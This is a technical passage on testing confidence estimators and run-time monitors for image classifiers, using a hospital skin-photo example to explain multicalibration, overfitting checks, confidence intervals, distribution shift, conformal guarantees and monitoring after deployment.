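Suppose the hospital's classifier gives each of 1,000 photographs an MSP of 0.80, and 800 of its predictions are right. Half of the photographs come from an old camera and half from a new one. The classifier is right on 65% of the old camera's photographs and 95% of the new one's. MSP is perfectly calibrated on the whole group, but it can't rank the predictions because they all have the same score, so its AUROC is 50%. An estimator that detects which camera was used could output 0.65 and 0.95, which gives an AUROC of 73%.

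Multicalibration is the property that MSP lacks here. A score is multicalibrated if its stated confidence matches accuracy within every group in a chosen collection, and not only on average. The same failure appears if the estimator's task is to predict the classifier's loss. Take the squared loss (C − s)², where C is the correctness label and s is the MSP. If s were the true probability of being right, the expected loss would be s(1 − s), which is the classifier's own estimate of its loss. In a group where the true share of right predictions is q, the expected loss differs from that estimate by

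expected loss − s(1 − s) = (1 − 2s)(q − s)

For all 1,000 photographs, the classifier's own estimate of its loss is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The formula adds (−0.6)(−0.15) = 0.09 for the old camera and subtracts 0.09 for the new one, so the actual losses are 0.25 and 0.07. A loss predictor that can distinguish the cameras can output these values instead of 0.16. If q equalled s for both cameras, the right-hand side would be zero and knowing the camera would not help.

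Gollakota and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does a Predictor Know Its Own Loss?* that a loss predictor that improves on the classifier's own estimate reveals a failure of multicalibration, and that anyone who finds such a failure can use it to build a better loss predictor. Beating the classifier's self-estimate is therefore about as hard as finding groups in which its confidence is wrong.

Zhu and colleagues explain the limits of calibration by splitting a score's expected loss into calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss. Grouping loss arises when predictions with the same score have different true chances of being right. In the camera example, calibration loss is zero, grouping loss is 0.15² = 0.0225 and irreducible loss is 0.1375, for a total of 0.16. Recalibrating MSP can't remove the grouping loss, because any function of MSP alone gives both cameras the same score.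 An estimator that takes the camera as an input can remove all of it.

The estimator also needs labels that show the difference between the cameras, and a classifier that has memorised its training photographs provides almost no such labels from them. This may be why reading more of the network's activations often doesn't help, because the classifier's last layer has already used the same features to fit the same training answers.

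A real difference between groups can also disappear after deployment. If the classifier is right on 80% of photographs from each camera at a second hospital, an estimator that still outputs 0.65 and 0.95 has an expected loss of 0.1825, while MSP's is still 0.16. The head that Singh and colleagues trained on concert recordings showed a more extreme version of this reversal.

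## How to test a confidence estimator for overfitting

Testing a confidence estimator for overfitting requires four non-overlapping sets of labelled examples: one to train the task model, one to train the estimator, one to choose the estimator's settings and cut-off, and one for the final test.

### Separate data for each step

Suppose the hospital has 60,000 labelled photographs and its classifier is right on 94% of new ones. It could divide them like this:

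1. Train the classifier on 50,000 photographs.
2. Run it on another 5,000 and train the estimator on the resulting correctness labels, which include about 300 errors.
3. Use another 2,000, with about 120 errors, to choose the estimator's settings and cut-off.
4. Change nothing further, and test once on the last 3,000, with about 180 errors.

If the estimator catches 95% of the errors in its own training data but only 70% in the final test, at the same false-alarm rate, it has overfitted its labels. If it also catches 95% in the third step, the choice of settings is the more likely cause of the drop. This procedure leaves the classifier 10,000 fewer photographs to learn from. All photographs of one patient must go into the same part, for the same reason that Dario and colleagues split their landing images by runway. Engineers who change the estimator after seeing the final test result need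 new test data.

A hospital that can't spare so many photographs can use out-of-fold predictions. It divides the 50,000 training photographs into five parts and trains five copies of the classifier, each on four of the parts. Each copy then classifies the part it has not seen. If the copies are right 93% of the time, they make 3,500 errors, compared with the 50 training errors in the earlier example.

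This requires five extra training runs, and the labels describe the copies instead of the deployed classifier. The mismatch matters most for an estimator that uses hidden-layer activations as input, because neuron 12 may respond to colour in one copy and to the lesion's border in another. An estimator that uses the photograph or the softmax probabilities mostly avoids this problem. With any of these inputs, the final test has to use the deployed classifier.

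### Errors limit what a test can establish

An estimator that catches 16 of 20 errors has a catch rate of 80%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. If it catches 160 of 200 errors, the rate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 74% to 85%. If the classifier is wrong 5% of the time, the hospital has to label about 400 photographs to find 20 errors and about 4,000 to find 200.

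Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024), in *Monitizer*, present a tool for tuning and comparing run-time monitors that calculates intervals with a simpler formula:

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the observed rate and n is the number of examples. For a catch rate, n must be the number of errors. Using all 400 photographs instead of the 20 errors would give an interval of 76% to 84%, which is far too narrow. The formula is also unreliable for small n. If an estimator catches all 20 errors, the formula gives an interval of zero width at 100%, while the exact interval starts at 83%.

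A comparison between the estimator and maximum softmax probability (MSP) should use the same predictions and the same false-alarm rate for both. Suppose the estimator catches 16 of 20 errors and MSP catches 13. The test uses only the errors that one method catches and the other misses, say four for the estimator and one for MSP. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 37.5% of the time, so the lead is weak evidence that the estimator is better. With ten times as many errors and a split of 40 to 10, the probability would be below one in 10,000. The comparison takes very little work and shows whether the estimator is worth having.

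### Picking the best of many

Engineers usually train several estimators, with different layers, losses and network sizes, and keep whichever does best on the validation data. Suppose every candidate really catches 70% of errors at the same false-alarm rate. The table shows the selected estimator's average catch rate on the validation data, assuming the candidates' results vary independently.

| Errors in validation set | One candidate | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
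|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 85% | 91% |
| 200 | 70% | 75% | 77% |
| 2,000 | 70% | 72% | 72% |

If 50 candidate estimators each catch 70% of errors in use, independently of one another, the best of them on a test set with 20 errors will appear to catch 91% on average. Real candidates tend to catch the same errors, which makes the overestimate smaller but doesn't eliminate it. The number of candidates can also be much larger than 50, as in SelfChecker, which chooses among up to a million layer combinations.

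Testing the selected estimator on fresh data removes the inflation from the reported score. If the data contain too few errors for another split, the engineers can cross-validate the whole search. In each of five rounds, they select an estimator on four fifths of the data and score it on the remaining fifth. This takes five times the computation, and the resulting score measures the search procedure rather than any one estimator, since each round may select a different one.

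### Repeated training runs

A confidence interval for a single estimator accounts for random variation in the test examples but not in training. Training starts from random weights and visits the examples in random order, so a second run can give a noticeably different estimator. Retraining only the estimator misses part of this variation, because a retrained task model makes different errors. The engineers should therefore retrain both the task model and the estimator several times and report every run, although this takes several times the original computation.

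*Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) compares several methods, including Flipout, which gives a network random weights drawn from learned distributions. On traffic signs, some Flipout training runs never produced a usable classifier. Weiss and Tonella ran the evaluation several times and put one successful run in the main results. They disclose this and follow up with extra experiments. The successful run shows how well Flipout can work, but an engineer also needs to know how often training fails.

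### Tests for learned shortcuts

Control labels help show whether an estimator could be relying on a shortcut such as the grainy camera. They are especially useful for probes, which often have more input features than training examples. A linear probe that reads 4,096 activations can usually fit any labels on 4,000 examples perfectly, even random ones, so a perfect score on its training data is not evidence that it will work on new data.

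Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 for probes that read grammatical properties from language models. They gave each word a random label, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the probe to predict it. Because the labels have no meaning, a probe can do well only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If selectivity is low, the probe's accuracy on the real task may also come from memorisation.

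The hospital can adapt the idea in two ways:

- It gives each patient a random label and trains the estimator to predict it. On new patients the AUROC should be close to 50%. A much higher value suggests that photographs of the same patients ended up in both the training and the test data.
- It gives each clinic a random label. A high AUROC on new photographs from the same clinics shows that the estimator can recognise the clinic. It doesn't prove that the estimator uses this to predict errors, but it is a reason to check.

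Each control costs one more training run of the estimator and no new labels.

Another easy check is to withhold part of the input. The engineers cover the lesion in every photograph, retrain the estimator, and measure how much its AUROC drops. If it falls only from 85% to 80%, most of the signal comes from outside the lesion. That signal may still be legitimate, since a blurred photograph is harder to classify. For language models, the equivalent is to give a simple classifier only the length or topic of the question.

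Splitting the data by source tests whether a cue carries over to new sources. The hospital holds out each clinic in turn, trains the estimator on the others, and tests it on the one held out. If there are no clear sources, the hospital can group the test examples by their similarity to the training data, as Škrinjar and colleagues did for AlphaFold 3. The number of sources limits this test, because a thousand errors from one new clinic measure performance there precisely but give little information about the next clinic.

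### Why one shifted dataset says little about the next

*Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019) proposed a fixed set of tests for monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs. The tests use six combinations of familiar and unfamiliar images and seven measures. All monitors must be applied to the same task model and have access to the same internal information, and nobody may use the unfamiliar images to design a monitor.

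Henriksson and colleagues tested maximum softmax probability (MSP) on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 91.9% accuracy, using equal numbers of images from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The AUROC for separating the two was 85.7%, but a cut-off that rejected 5% of the CIFAR-10 images caught only 28% of the Tiny ImageNet images. To bring accuracy on the accepted images back to 91.9%, the monitor had to reject 77% of all images, and some errors remained even among the most confident predictions. These results may understate MSP's performance, because they count every prediction on Tiny ImageNet as wrong, although it shares some classes with CIFAR-10.

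They also trained a variational autoencoder, a network that estimates how typical an image is, on simulated motorway scenes in sunshine. It separated these scenes perfectly from both foggy motorways and city streets, with an AUROC of 100% in each case. The scores for city streets were closer to those for the familiar scenes, so city streets were harder to detect. Another of the seven measures is the largest share of images the monitor can accept without accepting any unfamiliar ones. It was 50% for fog and 62% for city streets, which wrongly suggests that city streets were easier to detect. When separation is perfect, this measure equals the share of familiar images in the test set, and the city test set had fewer unfamiliar images.

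Azeem and colleagues compared many more monitors on a classifier of handwritten digits. The table shows AUROC, in per cent, for separating ordinary digits from altered or unfamiliar images. GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients, and MDS measures how far an image's features lie from each class's average.

| Images to detect | MSP | Energy | Largest logit | GradNorm | MDS on GPU | MDS on CPU |
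|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 61 | 65 | 35 | 89 | 62 | 55 |
| Changed contrast | 46 | 41 | 59 | 20 | 64 | 46 |
| Inverted colours | 56 | 21 | 79 | 0 | 100 | 12 |
| Rotation | 62 | 61 | 39 | 79 | 69 | 52 |
| Japanese characters | 82 | 82 | 18 | 84 | 98 | 53 |

GradNorm is the best of these estimators on noise and the worst on inverted colours, where it scores every inverted digit as more familiar than every ordinary one. An engineer who tested it only on noise would have missed this failure.

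Some of the low numbers may come from programming errors. Energy and the largest logit normally rank images almost identically, as they did in Zhu and colleagues' tests, but here their AUROCs add up to 100 in every row, so one of the two scores probably has the wrong sign. A wrong sign wouldn't explain GradNorm's results of 89 and 0, because reversing it would only turn them into 11 and 100.

Hardware can affect an estimator's results. In MDS, the GPU and CPU calculations differed by at most a millionth, but a later step magnified the difference so much that AUROC on inverted digits dropped from 100% to 12%. The final test should therefore run on the same kind of hardware as the deployed system.

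Tuning a monitor for one shift also affects its results on others. Azeem and colleagues tuned several monitors to detect CIFAR-10 photographs while accepting at least 70% of ordinary digits. A monitor that fits a bell curve to each neuron's values then detected 99% of the photographs, while the energy monitor detected 17%. The comparison isn't fair, because the bell-curve monitor rejected 29% of ordinary digits and the energy monitor rejected only 3%. The bell-curve monitor also flagged 29% of noisy digits, no higher than its rate on ordinary ones. The energy monitor flagged 8% of noisy digits, more than twice its rate on ordinary ones.

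Azeem and colleagues use separate validation and test images for each shift, so that tuning doesn't inflate the result for that shift. This method suits an engineer who knows which shifts to expect, such as radar noise in bad weather. To test for unexpected shifts, the engineer can leave one kind of shift out of the tuning, test on it, and repeat this for each kind. The worst result is more informative than the average, which can hide a score of zero on one kind of shift. The test also needs labels for whether the classifier was correct on each shifted image, because flagging a noisy digit that it classifies correctly is a false alarm.

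### Scoring the model and monitor together

Like Henne and colleagues, Weiss and Tonella judge the model and its monitor as one system. They combine the accuracy a on accepted inputs with the share r of inputs accepted:

S = (1 + β²)·a·r / (β²·a + r)

With β = 1, this is the harmonic mean of the two, and a smaller β gives more weight to accuracy. If the model outputs numbers instead of classes, an engineer first has to rescale its performance measure to between 0 and 1.

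They set the cut-off using only false alarms on ordinary validation data. They argue that known errors can't represent all the conditions that will cause errors in use, so nobody should choose a cut-off by maximising a measure such as F1 on them. SelfChecker uses that method to choose layers. Known errors are still useful for measuring how many of them the cut-off catches.

In *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, Weiss and Tonella (2021) applied MSP to corrupted images of handwritten digits. With a cut-off set for 10% false alarms, the system accepted 48% of the images and was right on 96% of those, so S = 2 × 0.96 × 0.48 / (0.96 + 0.48) = 0.64. The table also includes results for a looser cut-off and for the same classifier with no monitor. The last two columns and the S value without a monitor are calculated from the published figures. The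 cost column counts an error as 1 and a rejected image as 0.1, as in the earlier dermatologist example.

| Cut-off | Accepted | Accuracy on accepted | S, β = 1 | S, β = 0.25 | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100% | 74% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Set for 1% false alarms | 82% | 84% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| Set for 10% false alarms | 48% | 96% | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.07 |

With β = 1, the system with no monitor ranks best, although it is wrong on a quarter of the images. With β = 0.25, the ranking reverses. The measure is useful for comparing monitors at a chosen β, but β has no obvious meaning in practice. A hospital that can estimate the cost of an error and the cost of a referral should compare expected costs instead.

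By the same figures, the cut-off produced a false-alarm rate of roughly 38% under shift instead of the intended 10%. The classifier was right on 74% of the corrupted images. The system accepted 48% of the images and was right on 96% of those, so it accepted correct predictions for 46% of all the images (0.48 × 0.96). The monitor therefore rejected about 28 of every 74 correct predictions.

### What statistical guarantees add

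Conformal methods turn a score from any estimator into a decision with a guaranteed error rate. Suppose a hospital sorts the scores of 999 correct predictions on held-out photographs and sets its cut-off at the 100th lowest. If a new correct prediction comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls below the cut-off is at most 100 in 1,000, or 10%.

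The guarantee that false alarms stay at 10% holds even for a badly overfitted estimator or one that outputs random numbers. The random estimator would catch only about 10% of errors, so meeting the guarantee does not show that an estimator can detect errors. The 10% is also an average over all photographs, so the false alarm rate could be 2% for one camera and 18% for another.

The best-known conformal method outputs a set of possible classes that contains the right one at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 95%. Suppose 80% of photographs get a single class and the other 20% get both "benign" and "malignant". The sets with both classes always contain the right class, so if the overall rate is exactly 95%, all the errors are among the single-class sets. A hospital that acts on the single-class sets will be wrong on 5/80 of them, or 6.25%, rather than 5%.

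Uncertainty wrappers, which Kläs and colleagues developed, give a separate upper limit on the task model's error rate for each kind of situation. A decision tree groups inputs by conditions that affect quality, such as rain or darkness, and the wrapper calculates each group's limit from the model's errors on separate calibration data. Ten errors in 500 images and one error in 50 both give an observed rate of 2%, but the 95% upper limit is about 3.4% for the first and about 9.1% for the second. Dividing inputs into smaller groups describes conditions more precisely but requires more calibration data to give useful limits.

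Both methods assume that new data resemble the calibration data. The corrupted digits broke that assumption, and the false-alarm rate rose to almost four times its target. Kläs and colleagues add a separate estimate of whether the system is operating outside its intended conditions, but that estimate can cover only changes that someone thought to check for.

### Checking the estimator after release

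Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 studies and industry publications on monitoring deployed models. What an engineer can check depends on the labels:

| Labels available | What engineers can check |
|---|---|
| All, soon after each prediction | Accuracy, catch rate, false alarms and calibration |
| Some, or only after a delay | Estimates of the same measures, with wider intervals or out of date |
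| None | Changes in the inputs, predictions and confidence scores, and disagreement with a second model |

Nearly half of the reviewed publications describe monitoring that needs no labels. Naveed and colleagues warn that a change in the data doesn't always affect accuracy, so such an alarm may be false. Missing a real drop in accuracy is more dangerous, and this can happen when the relation between inputs and right answers changes while the inputs look the same. An estimator's average score can't establish whether accuracy has fallen, because the engineer still needs to check the estimator's reliability. A sudden rise in the share of flagged predictions is still a useful warning. On the corrupted digits, 52% of images were rejected, against 12% of ordinary ones.

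When labels arrive late, a hospital learns about a problem only after acting on many more predictions. Naveed and colleagues note that some methods ignore this delay, and others assume that expert labels are always correct. A prediction can also change the outcome later used as its label, for instance when it leads a doctor to treat the patient.

Labels may also arrive mainly for the flagged cases, which makes the estimator look better than it is. Suppose it flags 150 of 1,000 photographs in a week, and the dermatologist finds 30 errors among them. The hospital also checks a random 85 of the 850 accepted photographs and finds two errors. Counting only the known errors suggests that the estimator caught 30 of 32, or 94%. But two errors in a tenth of the accepted photographs imply about 20 in all of them, so the better estimate is 30 of 50, or 60%. This estimate is still uncertain, because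 two errors in 85 are consistent with a catch rate from about 30% to 93%. The hospital needs several weeks of such checks to narrow the range, and has to start again whenever it retrains the classifier.

Few monitoring methods have been tested under these conditions. Only about 13% of the reviewed publications evaluated their methods in industry or with practitioners, and the review does not cover large language models.
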